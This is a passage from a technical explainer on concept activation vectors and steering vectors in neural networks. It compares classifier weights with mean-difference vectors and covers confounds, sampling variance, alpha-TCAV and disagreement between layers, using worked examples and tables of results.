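Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two distributions, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how widely the activations spread around those averages, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples. More examples shrink the vector's covariance, so repeated runs agree more closely. They don't change the expected vector, in which the negatives count as much as the concept examples. An analyst who decides what to include as a "random photo" therefore sets μ₋ and Σ₋, a choice Schnoor and colleagues call "rather arbitrary". Someone could also choose the negatives to make a CAV produce a misleading explanation.

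Schnoor and colleagues also found that a classifier trained with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives almost exactly the same direction as the mean-difference vector if the penalty is strong and the two sets of examples are equally large.

### The same examples without a probe

Mean-difference vectors inherit the problem with confounds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested them on the same network, concepts and photos, and the vectors' accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.5% when the backgrounds changed. Only 14% of the vectors' positive contributions fell inside the outlines. The vectors did slightly worse than the classifiers on all these measures.

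As the number of concept examples grew from 10 to 250, the classifiers' accuracy kept improving, while that of the mean-difference vectors hardly changed. A classifier can reduce the weight of a confound once it has enough counterexamples, but in an average of 100 photos, each counterexample contributes only 1%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that mean-difference vectors could be useful for removing a bias from a model, because they capture everything that goes together with the concept.

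Vectors for different concepts can also remain entangled. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed mean-difference vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity photos. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar vectors. When they added the "necktie" vector to the internal representation of an image generator, the people in the pictures got neckties, but some also got moustaches and glasses. They show this in a few pictures but don't count how often it happens.

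Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on language models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts from two equally large sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, and in the other, about 90% of the examples came from a single group of related topics. Their basic vector was the concept's average minus the mean of all the classes' averages. With the skewed examples, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction. Its steering score, which combines how well the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads, was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, down from 0.565 with the natural mix. Removing only the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

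A steering vector can also pick up the form of an answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory items, the models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction", so the vector captured a preference for one answer, which doesn't help in judging the statements. Using principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation, instead of averages led to the same failure. Steering with that vector lowered accuracy to 44.2% on items where one statement followed from the other.

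Concept regions are harder to judge, because Nicolson and colleagues left them to future work. They probably have the same problem, and a curved boundary might make it worse by fitting the ten exceptions as special cases and keeping the grass rule everywhere else.

If every example of "red" is a triangle, none of these methods can learn from the examples whether a red square should count. A method might still classify the square correctly, but only because of a built-in preference or the way the network happens to represent colour.

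### What the remedies achieve

The grass cancels out of the mean difference if it is equally common in both sets. Xenos and colleagues compared two sets, and the basic vector scored almost twice as high with the natural mix of topics as with the skewed one, which gives an idea of how much balance can matter.

Matched pairs go further by giving each concept example a counterpart that differs only in the concept, but such pairs are hard to write. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates free-form pairs with someone who is happy because it is sunny and someone who is not happy because it is raining, so the weather differs as well as the mood. Multiple-choice pairs like those of Panickssery and colleagues, which use the same question with opposite answers, are easier to match. But if the desired answer always came first, the vector could also encode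 the letter "A".

Hard negatives are negative examples that contain the confound, such as photos of grass without stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend them but didn't measure their effect. It is also easy to use too many. If every negative shows grass and 90% of the striped photos do, the grass term becomes −0.1g, and the mean-difference vector points slightly away from grass. In the melanoma case, the new negatives raised accuracy by about ten percentage points but also seem to have introduced a new confound.

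Better measurements support spatial alignment. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a segmentation probe, whose contributions at each position must match the object's outline. They also averaged its vector with the standard one to get a mixed vector. Separately, they tried pooling, which sums each feature's activations over all positions so that a probe can't weight the same feature differently in different places.

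| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Positive contributions inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
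| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Pooling improves the standard classifier on all three measures and needs no extra labels, so it is worth using for objects that can appear anywhere in a photo. The pooled segmentation probe has the highest hard accuracy, but that is still only 60.7%, and the probe loses ten points of ordinary accuracy and requires outlines. It also tends to rely more on textures, such as a car's shiny metal, than on more distinctive parts such as wheels, and it can't help with concepts that have no location.

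Other remedies keep the same examples and correct the vector afterwards. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed each standard vector's component along the false-positive vector. This made roads and vegetation much less prominent in images generated for "car", but they judged the effect only by eye. Xenos and colleagues keep only the part of a steering vector that lies in directions where the concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts. With the skewed examples and no topic labels, the corrected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the natural mix. Other researchers should repeat this test, because it was small, the team was testing its own method, and several team members work for a company, Tavus.

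Erogullari and colleagues adjusted many concept vectors together, with a penalty for vectors that were not perpendicular to each other. With a moderate penalty, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and on average separated their concepts about as well as before, although separation got worse for "young" and better for "pale skin". With a very large penalty, separation dropped sharply.

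They also tested whether the adjustment helps to remove a concept. They trained a network to recognise blond hair on photos in which a timestamp appeared on 40% of the blond people and 0.5% of the others, so the network learned to rely on the timestamp. A white box often appeared with it. Suppressing the timestamp with its ordinary mean-difference vector helped a little on photos with timestamps but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. The adjusted vector worked well on both. However, the method can only separate concepts that someone has labelled, so grass would stay in the "striped" vector unless the analyst had thought to label it. Making vectors perpendicular can also be wrong, especially for concepts that really share features.

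Mislabelled examples are a different problem, and a better way of averaging can reduce their effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that swapping the positive and negative examples in some of the pairs made steering vectors less effective for most behaviours. Vectors computed with a robust estimate of the average, which discounts outliers, worked as well as vectors from clean data until about 30% of the pairs were corrupt. A robust estimate probably wouldn't help with confounds. If 90% of the striped photos show grass, the outliers are the striped photos without grass, so the estimate would discount the photos the analyst needs most.

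## Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

A linear classifier's weights can point away from "striped" even if the striped photos and the random ones contain equal amounts of grass. This happens because photos also vary in ways unrelated to the labels, such as in brightness, and the classifier separates them better if its weights compensate for this variation. Mean-difference vectors avoid this problem, though they still pick up confounds.

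### Filters and patterns

The distinction between a filter and a pattern explains the fault. It comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to predict a person's behaviour from brain recordings. The largest weights in these models don't always show which brain areas are involved, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explained why. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. It can differ a lot from the signal's pattern, which describes how the data change when the signal changes.

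*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, gives an example. Suppose one measurement equals the behaviour minus some noise, and a second measurement contains only that noise. Adding the two predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both get a weight of 1. But the second measurement is unrelated to the behaviour, so its entry in the pattern is zero.

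A CAV consists of a classifier's weights, so it is a filter. An analyst who interprets it as the direction in which stripes move the activations is treating it as a pattern instead.

Pahde and colleagues describe the difference as two regressions that run in opposite directions. To get a filter, one predicts the label from the activations, so all the weights have to work together. To get a pattern, one predicts each activation separately from the label. The solution for one activation is

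pattern entry = covariance of the activation with the label ÷ variance of the label

When striped photos are labeled 1 and random photos 0, the pattern is the mean-difference vector, which is the average activation for striped photos minus the average for random ones. If p₊ is the share of striped photos and p₋ the share of random ones, the covariance between the activations and the label is p₊p₋ times this vector, and the variance of the label is p₊p₋. Dividing the covariance by the variance cancels p₊p₋ and leaves the vector.

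### Deriving the classifier's direction

To see how far a filter can be from the pattern, suppose that the activations of striped photos follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around an average μ₊. Those of random photos follow a distribution of the same shape around μ₋. The covariance matrix Σ describes that shape: it lists how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair of activations varies together. The probability density at a point a is then proportional to

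exp(−½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ is the average of the distribution in question. If both kinds of photo are equally common, the best possible classifier picks the one with the higher density at a. It can do this by checking whether the logarithm of the ratio is positive:

½ (a − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ₋) − ½ (a − μ₊)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ₊)

When we multiply this out, the term aᵀΣ⁻¹a appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is a constant plus the dot product of a with Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This has the form of a linear classifier, w · a + b, with the weights

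w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The classifier's direction is therefore the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. It matches the direction of the mean difference if all activations vary equally and independently, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then only changes the vector's length. Otherwise the two directions usually differ.

Multiplying both sides by Σ recovers the pattern from the filter. Brain researchers use this conversion. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* multiplies its classifiers' weights by the covariance matrix of the data before interpreting them.

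### A worked example

Suppose stripes raise a₁ by 1 and leave a₂ unchanged, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Both activations also vary with the brightness of the photo, which is equally distributed in the two sets. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = 2.78 × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (1, 0) gives a vector along (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees away from the true direction.

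The negative weight makes the classifier more accurate. On its own, a₂ contains no information about stripes, but it indicates how bright the photo is. Subtracting 0.8a₂ from a₁ removes much of the variation due to brightness and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. As a result, the classifier labels 80% of the photos correctly, compared with 69% for a classifier that uses the mean-difference vector, even though the mean-difference vector points exactly in the concept's direction and the classifier's weight vector does not.

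This can reverse the conclusion of a TCAV test. Suppose the gradient of the zebra output is (0.5, 1) for every zebra photo. Adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0), which raises the output, so the TCAV score should be 1. Along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the score is 0. An analyst would conclude that stripes lower the zebra output. Larger samples wouldn't help, because the classifier's weights would get closer to (1, −0.8).

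The size of the error depends on how the analyst trains the classifier. The penalty in ridge regression has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to the variance of every activation. If we add 9, the weights in the example point along (10, −0.8), less than 5 degrees from the true direction. This is why ridge regression with a strong penalty agrees with the mean difference, as the previous section mentioned. However, analysts who choose the penalty for the highest accuracy have no reason to choose one this strong.

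### What happens when there is also a confound

Now suppose the striped photos also contain more grass, and grass raises a₂. The average of a₂ then also differs between the two sets. That difference comes from the grass, so the correct direction for stripes is still (1, 0).

| Difference in a₂ due to grass | Mean-difference vector | Its error | Classifier's weights | Their error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
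| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | (1, −0.8) | 39° |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 27° | (0.6, −0.3) | 27° |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 39° | (0.36, 0) | 0° |

With a difference of 0.5, both vectors are about 27 degrees off, on opposite sides of the true direction. With a difference of 0.8, the classifier is exactly right because its correction for brightness happens to cancel the error from the grass. An analyst who doesn't know the true direction can't tell when this coincidence occurs. Still, the example shows that the mean difference isn't always the better choice, because it removes the error due to noise (variation unrelated to the labels) but keeps all of the error due to confounds. This fits the earlier finding by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues that mean-difference vectors did slightly worse than classifiers when the backgrounds changed.

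### Changing the scale of an activation

Changing the scale of an activation also affects filters and patterns differently. If we multiply one activation by 1,000, its entry in the mean-difference vector grows by a factor of 1,000, so the vector still describes how the activations move. In logistic regression without a penalty, the corresponding weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000, which keeps the classifier's score the same.

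Even a much smaller change can matter. Suppose stripes move the activations along (1, 1), and the classifier's weights also point along (1, 1). If we double a₁ and halve its weight to keep the classifier's predictions the same, stripes move the activations along (2, 1), while the weights point along (0.5, 1), 37 degrees away. This problem led Park and colleagues to look for a special inner product. The mean difference avoids it because it doesn't rely on the perpendicular to a boundary.

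Pahde and colleagues tested whether rescaling the activations before training would fix the classifiers. Rescaling brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction, but the mean-difference vectors were still closer.

### Tests where the direction is known

Real networks aren't Gaussian, and nobody knows in advance which direction "striped" has. Pahde and colleagues therefore built three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept while keeping the rest of the image the same:

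- **Skin lesions:** they wrote a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma images.
- **Hand X-rays:** the network had to predict an age group, and they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- **FunnyBirds:** these computer-generated birds belong to ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a beak of a certain shape and colour. All other parts are random.

For each pair of images, one with the concept and one without, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and treated the result as the true direction. They measured the average cosine similarity between these differences and a concept vector. In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the mean-difference vectors were closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights at every layer on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from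 those without it. This is the same trade-off as in the worked example.

There is also some evidence that the mechanism is the same. In three networks, the classifiers' weights had larger errors for activations that varied more, but the mean-difference vectors showed no such trend. The classifiers' vectors also got worse quickly as more images were mislabeled, while the mean-difference vectors stayed close to the true direction.

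These datasets suit mean-difference vectors in one respect. In FunnyBirds, the parts that don't define the class are random, so they are mostly noise, which averaging removes. In ordinary photos, more of the unrelated features would be confounds, which averaging doesn't remove. The results therefore support the claim about noise but don't show that a mean-difference vector from ordinary photos points in the right direction.

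### Effects on TCAV and on correcting a network

FunnyBirds also allows a check of TCAV scores, because the network can't recognise a class without using the part that defines it. A good concept vector should therefore give a score far from the neutral 0.5. Mean-difference vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all ten classes in both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to 0.5 on average, although most of those classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new images. High accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out this fault.

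In ResNet18, all the methods got the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues think this is because the sensitivity spreads over the whole image, so noise in irrelevant areas matters less. Their measure treats a score of 0 like a score of 1, so it wouldn't detect a vector that consistently pointed the wrong way.

A second application is to make a network stop relying on a misleading feature. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that used the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut, then trained them further with an added penalty equal to the square of the conceptual sensitivity along the shortcut's vector. The penalty is zero if a small step in that direction doesn't change the output. They then added the shortcut to every test image, including those of the other classes, and measured accuracy. The table compares the uncorrected network with networks corrected using the best of four classifier-based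 vectors and using the mean-difference vector.

| Network and shortcut | Uncorrected | Best classifier-based vector | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
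| Vision transformer, timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |

The gain is large in one case and small in most others. On images without a timestamp, the corrected VGG16 dropped only from 82% to 80%. For band-aids, which actually appear in some of the skin images, the choice of vector hardly mattered. VGG16 rose from 75% to 79% with the mean difference and to 78% with the best classifier, and the other networks changed by at most one point. Band-aids had little effect on most of these networks before correction, so there was not much to correct.

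### FastCAV

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to compute CAVs more quickly. It subtracts the average of all examples, including the negative ones, from the average of the concept examples. In the toy layer from the first section, the concept average is (5.5, 5) and the overall average is (3.25, 3), which gives (2.25, 2), half the mean difference of (4.5, 4).

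For any examples, the overall average lies on the line between the averages of the two sets, so FastCAV's vector, which runs from the overall average to the concept average, has the same direction as the mean difference. After scaling to length 1, the two are identical. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists them as separate methods, but FastCAV is a mean-difference vector with a different justification.

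According to that justification, FastCAV should find the same direction as a support vector machine if both sets are equally large and follow Gaussian distributions, all activations vary equally and independently, and the layer has far more activations than there are examples. According to the derivation above, filter and pattern agree under these same conditions on the variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions probably don't hold in practice.

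For seven image networks, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and the support vector machine's CAV was between 0.81 and 0.90. The FastCAV paper describes this as high, which it is compared with random vectors, but it corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. Such a difference often has little effect on TCAV, which uses only the sign of each sensitivity. In the paper's examples, both methods gave similar scores and led to the same conclusions about which concepts mattered.

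FastCAV was about as accurate as the support vector machine on new images and 46 times faster on average, even though the mean difference was clearly the worse classifier in the worked example. In that example we knew the covariance matrix, but an analyst has to estimate it. For the last block of ResNet-50, this matrix has about five billion distinct entries, and Schmalwasser and colleagues used 120 images per vector. With so few images, ignoring the covariance can be better than estimating it badly. When the researchers tried a classifier that explicitly estimates the matrix, it was less accurate than FastCAV on seven of eight networks. On one of them, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 97% for FastCAV.

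There are exceptions, such as one layer of a vision transformer where the support vector machine was 95% accurate on a concept and FastCAV only 55%. Strongly correlated noise could cause such a gap. If the correlation in the worked example were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the classifier's accuracy would rise above 99%, while the mean difference would stay at 69%. The mean difference would still point in exactly the right direction, so low accuracy doesn't show that a mean-difference vector is wrong. The overall results don't show that FastCAV's directions are correct either, because Schmalwasser and colleagues measured accuracy, stability and agreement with other methods but had no known direction to compare with.

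### Concept Boundary Vectors

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, builds a concept vector using only examples near the boundary between two concepts. An algorithm picks out pairs of activations, one from each concept, on opposite sides of this boundary. Walker subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales the differences to length 1, and looks for the vector most similar to all of them. If "most similar" means the highest average cosine similarity, this vector points along the average of the scaled differences, which makes the method a kind of mean difference.

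Walker assumes that the activations of the two concepts are linearly separable and that one vector can capture most of a concept's meaning. An ordinary mean-difference vector doesn't require the first assumption.

Some choices of pairs could produce a vector that points away from the concept, as the classifier's weights do. In the toy layer, the closest pair of a striped and a random photo is (3, 6) and (0, 2). Their difference, (3, 4), has the same direction as the support vector machine's weights, because the examples closest to the boundary determine the widest gap. With more pairs, the resulting direction would probably lie between the classifier's direction and the mean difference.

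Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with each digit as a concept. A step along the boundary vector from one digit to another nearly always raised the second digit's output more than a step along the CAV did. This isn't strong evidence that the vector represents the digit better, because following the gradient always gives the largest increase for a step of a given length, whether or not the gradient's direction represents the digit.

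In another test, Walker added the vector from digit A to digit B to the vector from B to C, and checked whether the sum resembled the vector from A to C. Boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs. But unscaled mean-difference vectors would pass perfectly, because the average of B cancels out. Any method based on subtraction therefore does well on this test, even if confounds affect all the averages.

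### What the mean difference still assumes

Whether a filter or a pattern is better depends on what the analyst wants to do. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present, in tasks such as post-hoc concept bottlenecks. TCAV requires a pattern because the analyst needs to know how the activations change when the concept is added. The pentagon of features showed the same difference between measuring a feature and adding it.

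Steering also adds a concept to the activations, so it needs a pattern. Panickssery and colleagues steer language models with vectors that are averages of activation differences, so these vectors are already patterns. A probe's weights are a filter, and when they are used for steering, correlated noise can tilt them just as it tilts a CAV.

Replacing the weights with a mean difference stops noise and the scale of the activations from pulling the vector away from the concept, apart from the random error in any finite sample. But the mean difference still assumes that a concept has one direction. The regression behind the pattern assumes that stripes shift the activations of every photo by the same vector, plus noise.

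Suppose instead that stripes shift half the photos by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1). The mean difference is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the shift in any photo. If the zebra output depends only on a₂, adding stripes raises it for half the photos and lowers it for the others. The conceptual sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero for every photo, so the analyst would conclude that stripes have no effect.

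## How the result depends on sampling, layer and position

Repeating a TCAV test on the same network and concept can give a different result if the random photos change, the activations come from another layer, or the stripes are in another part of the photos. Sometimes the vector itself changes a lot. In other cases, a tiny change in the vector causes a large change in the TCAV score. This distinction matters for the newer methods because many of them use the vector but not the score.

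### What the significance test compares

Kim and colleagues dealt with sampling by repetition, typically with 500 reruns against new random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues ran a smaller version with these steps:

1. Train 30 CAVs for the concept, each with the same concept photos but a different random set, and compute a TCAV score for each.
2. Train "random CAVs" that separate one random set from another, and compute their scores too.
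3. Compare the two average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.
4. Accept the concept if the p-value is below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the averages were really equal.

The average score of the random CAVs is called the null, and it is usually very close to 0.5.

With many reruns, the test can detect very small differences. If the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 reruns are enough for an average of 0.52 to pass against a null of 0.50. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean that the concept matters much.

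The test also varies only the negatives. If the concept photos and random photos have a similar spread, the earlier covariance formula implies that a mean-difference vector from 30 concept photos and N random photos has a variance proportional to 1/30 + 1/N. Going from 30 random photos to an unlimited number only halves this variance. The remaining half comes from the choice of concept photos and can't be measured from the reruns, because they all use the same 30.

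### How quickly the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how much a CAV changes when only the random examples change. They measure this by summing the variances of its entries. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that this sum falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many should cut it to about a tenth. They assume, but do not prove, that the CAV approaches a fixed vector as N grows.

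They then trained CAVs with 10 to 300 random examples on image networks, language models, models that combine images and text, and a small network that predicts income. They report a decline of roughly 1/N in all of them. Their fitted curves, each of the form a/N + b, vary more than this suggests. The constant b is a floor that more random examples wouldn't remove. The table gives the values of the curves fitted to "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" for one layer of ResNet-50.

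| Method | Floor b | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |
| Mean difference | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Concept region | 0.023 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 11-fold |

A pure 1/N decline would give a 30-fold reduction. The mean difference comes closest, which makes sense because it is just a difference of averages. The support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, barely improves. One possible reason is that its training algorithm is itself random, which adds variation that more photos can't remove. (Only the reductions are comparable between rows, because the methods can produce vectors of different lengths, and the variance of a region is measured in a different space.)

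More concept examples also made the vectors more stable. Conceptual sensitivity stabilizes at the same rate as the vector because it is a dot product with it. Steering and post-hoc concept bottlenecks use the vector without counting signs, so for them it mainly matters that the vector is stable. For these uses, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference with as many random examples as possible.

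### Why the score may not settle

The TCAV score only counts how many sensitivities are positive. If a photo's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau call such photos borderline points and use them to explain why the variance of the score often stops falling.

The clearest case is a neutral concept at a layer after which the network is linear, such as the last block of ResNet-50, which is followed only by averaging and a linear classifier. The gradient of the zebra output at that layer is the same for every photo, so the conceptual sensitivity is too. Either all the zebra photos count as positive or none do, so the TCAV score is exactly 1 or 0.

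Suppose the shared gradient is (4, −3) and the CAV would be (0.6, 0.8) with unlimited photos. The true sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the concept is neutral. In practice, the CAV is slightly off:

| CAV in this run | Sensitivity of every photo | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.608, 0.794) | 0.05 | 1 |
| (0.592, 0.806) | −0.05 | 0 |

With a hundred times as many photos, the typical error in the CAV is ten times smaller, and so is the sensitivity. But the sensitivity is still positive in half the runs and negative in the other half, so the score's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for any N. This is the highest variance possible for a score between 0 and 1.

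Nicolson and colleagues avoid TCAV at these layers for this reason. At earlier layers, gradients differ between photos, so usually only some photos flip. The photos can still flip together because they all share the same CAV.

Few concepts are exactly neutral. If the sensitivity has a true value μ and a standard deviation of σ/√N, and its errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a positive sign is

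Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a nearly neutral concept with μ = 0.01σ, this gives 54% with 100 examples, 84% with 10,000 and 99.9% with 100,000. The score does settle in the end, but only with far more examples than analysts normally use.

How much this matters in practice depends on the network and the method. For the ResNet-50 layer in the table above, the variance of the logistic-regression scores levelled off at about 0.001, a standard deviation of 0.04. On the income network, with "male" and "female" as concepts, the fitted variance floors for the support vector machine were 0.05 to 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31, so an analyst could easily get a score of 0.4 in one run and 0.7 in the next. At the same two layers, the floors were at most about 0.02 for the mean difference and 0.005 for concept regions. Both newer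 methods can also have borderline points, so they inherit the problem in principle, but it was much milder in this test.

### Whether to split the examples into several runs

Averaging TCAV scores from s independent runs reduces the variance by a factor of s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples among several runs when the goal is a stable score.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute this in *α-TCAV*. Splitting the examples across several runs leaves fewer for each run, so each vector is noisier. This can hurt when the concept is clear. Suppose a concept is clearly positive, with √N μ/σ = 2. By the formula above, one vector trained on all the examples gives a positive sign 97.7% of the time, with a variance of 0.022. With four runs, each vector gets a quarter of the examples and is positive only 84.1% of the time. The average of the four scores has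 a higher variance, 0.033, and an expected value closer to 0.5. Splitting does help with borderline concepts. For a neutral concept, it lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the examples to compute one vector. They also propose counting each photo as Φ(α S(x)) instead of 0 or 1, where S(x) is its conceptual sensitivity, and averaging the results over the class. A sensitivity near zero then counts as roughly one half. The parameter α sets how sharply the value rises from 0 to 1 as sensitivity increases. With a very large α the method becomes ordinary TCAV, and with a very small one every score is 0.5.

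A single α for all photos works badly, because the sensitivity is noisier for some photos than for others. The recommended version therefore divides each photo's sensitivity by its own standard deviation τ, the amount by which it would vary if the examples were redrawn:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κ S(x)/τ(x)) over the class

For a mean-difference vector, τ is easy to estimate without estimating the full covariance matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of each example's activations with the photo's gradient, computes the variance of these products within each set, divides each variance by the size of its set, and adds the two results to get τ².

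There are two recommended values for κ:

- **κ = 1** turns each photo's contribution into the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior opinion about the sensitivity. A sensitivity of two standard deviations counts as 0.98, and one of a tenth of a standard deviation counts as 0.54.
- **κ = 1/√(s − 1)** gives the same expected score as averaging s ordinary runs. For five runs, κ is 0.5.

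Under the assumed model, the second choice never has higher variance than the average it imitates, and its variance is about a third lower for a neutral concept. However, it doesn't fully solve the problem from the linear case. The table shows each score's variance for a neutral concept when all photos share one gradient.

| Score | Variance, for any N |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one vector | 0.25 |
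| Ordinary TCAV, average of five runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 0.5 | 0.032 |

None of these values falls as N grows, because τ shrinks at the same rate as the sensitivity. With κ = 1, the score of a neutral concept is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. That is arguably correct for a probability, but an analyst who reads a score of 0.9 as strong evidence will sometimes be wrong. If α stays fixed while N grows, the score of a neutral concept settles at 0.5, but the analyst then has to choose α without a clear guide, and the result depends on the length of the vector.

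α-TCAV was also tested on bird photos, with ten attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples per vector. Each setting was repeated with 250 new draws of examples. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with α-TCAV at κ = 0.5, which also varied less than the average of five runs. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main gain is that an analyst can trust a single score more.

The bird photos also show that smoothing can't fix confounding between attributes and species. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute may partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with two reference vectors, one from all the reference photos pooled and one from comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. The two references often gave considerably different results. The error of some smoothed scores relative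 to the within-species reference rose slightly with more examples, because the vectors converged more closely on the confounded direction.

### One concept in two layers

Each layer has its own activations, so an analyst who tests several layers needs a new CAV for each one. Let f be the part of the network that computes a later layer's activations from those of an earlier layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

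f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

Since v₂ has to be the same for every input, differentiating both sides shows that f must have the same slope at a and a + v₁ for every a. They prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁.

Most networks break this condition with a simple operation called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a single activation and a step of 2:

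| Activation before the step | After the step | Change after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 |

No single v₂ can equal 2, 1 and 0. Two vectors can still be consistent if the step only affects activations that stay positive for every input, because the ReLU is linear for positive values.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far apart the two sides of the equation were for "striped" in a late layer of ResNet-50. The CAVs were more consistent than random vectors but not fully consistent. When they adjusted v₂ directly to reduce the mismatch, some of it remained. This suggests that no vector in the later layer would have matched exactly.

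Such a mismatch isn't necessarily harmful, because TCAV uses only the sign of the effect of a small step. But the signs can disagree too. In a network trained on the computer-generated Elements pictures, "cross" seemed to have a positive effect on the class "solid red squares" at the fourth of six layers and a negative effect at the fifth. The probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy couldn't be used to decide which result to trust. A negative effect is more plausible, since each picture has only four shapes and a cross takes a place that a red square could have had.

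The result also depended on the layer in networks trained on photos. For tigers and leopards, "striped" had a positive influence at a late layer of ResNet-50 and no detectable influence at earlier ones, although the probes were over 96% accurate at all of these layers. In the melanoma network, a ruler seemed to raise the melanoma output at one layer and lower it at another.

To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues took the scores that passed the significance test and counted the share of layers in which the score was above the null. They then computed

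consistency score = |2 × share − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0 if they are evenly split, and 0.5 if, for example, three out of four agree.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Cases with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Cases with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If the signs at four layers were coin tosses, the mean would be 0.375, so the layers agree far more often than chance predicts. Still, testing only one layer carries a real risk of getting a result that another layer would contradict.

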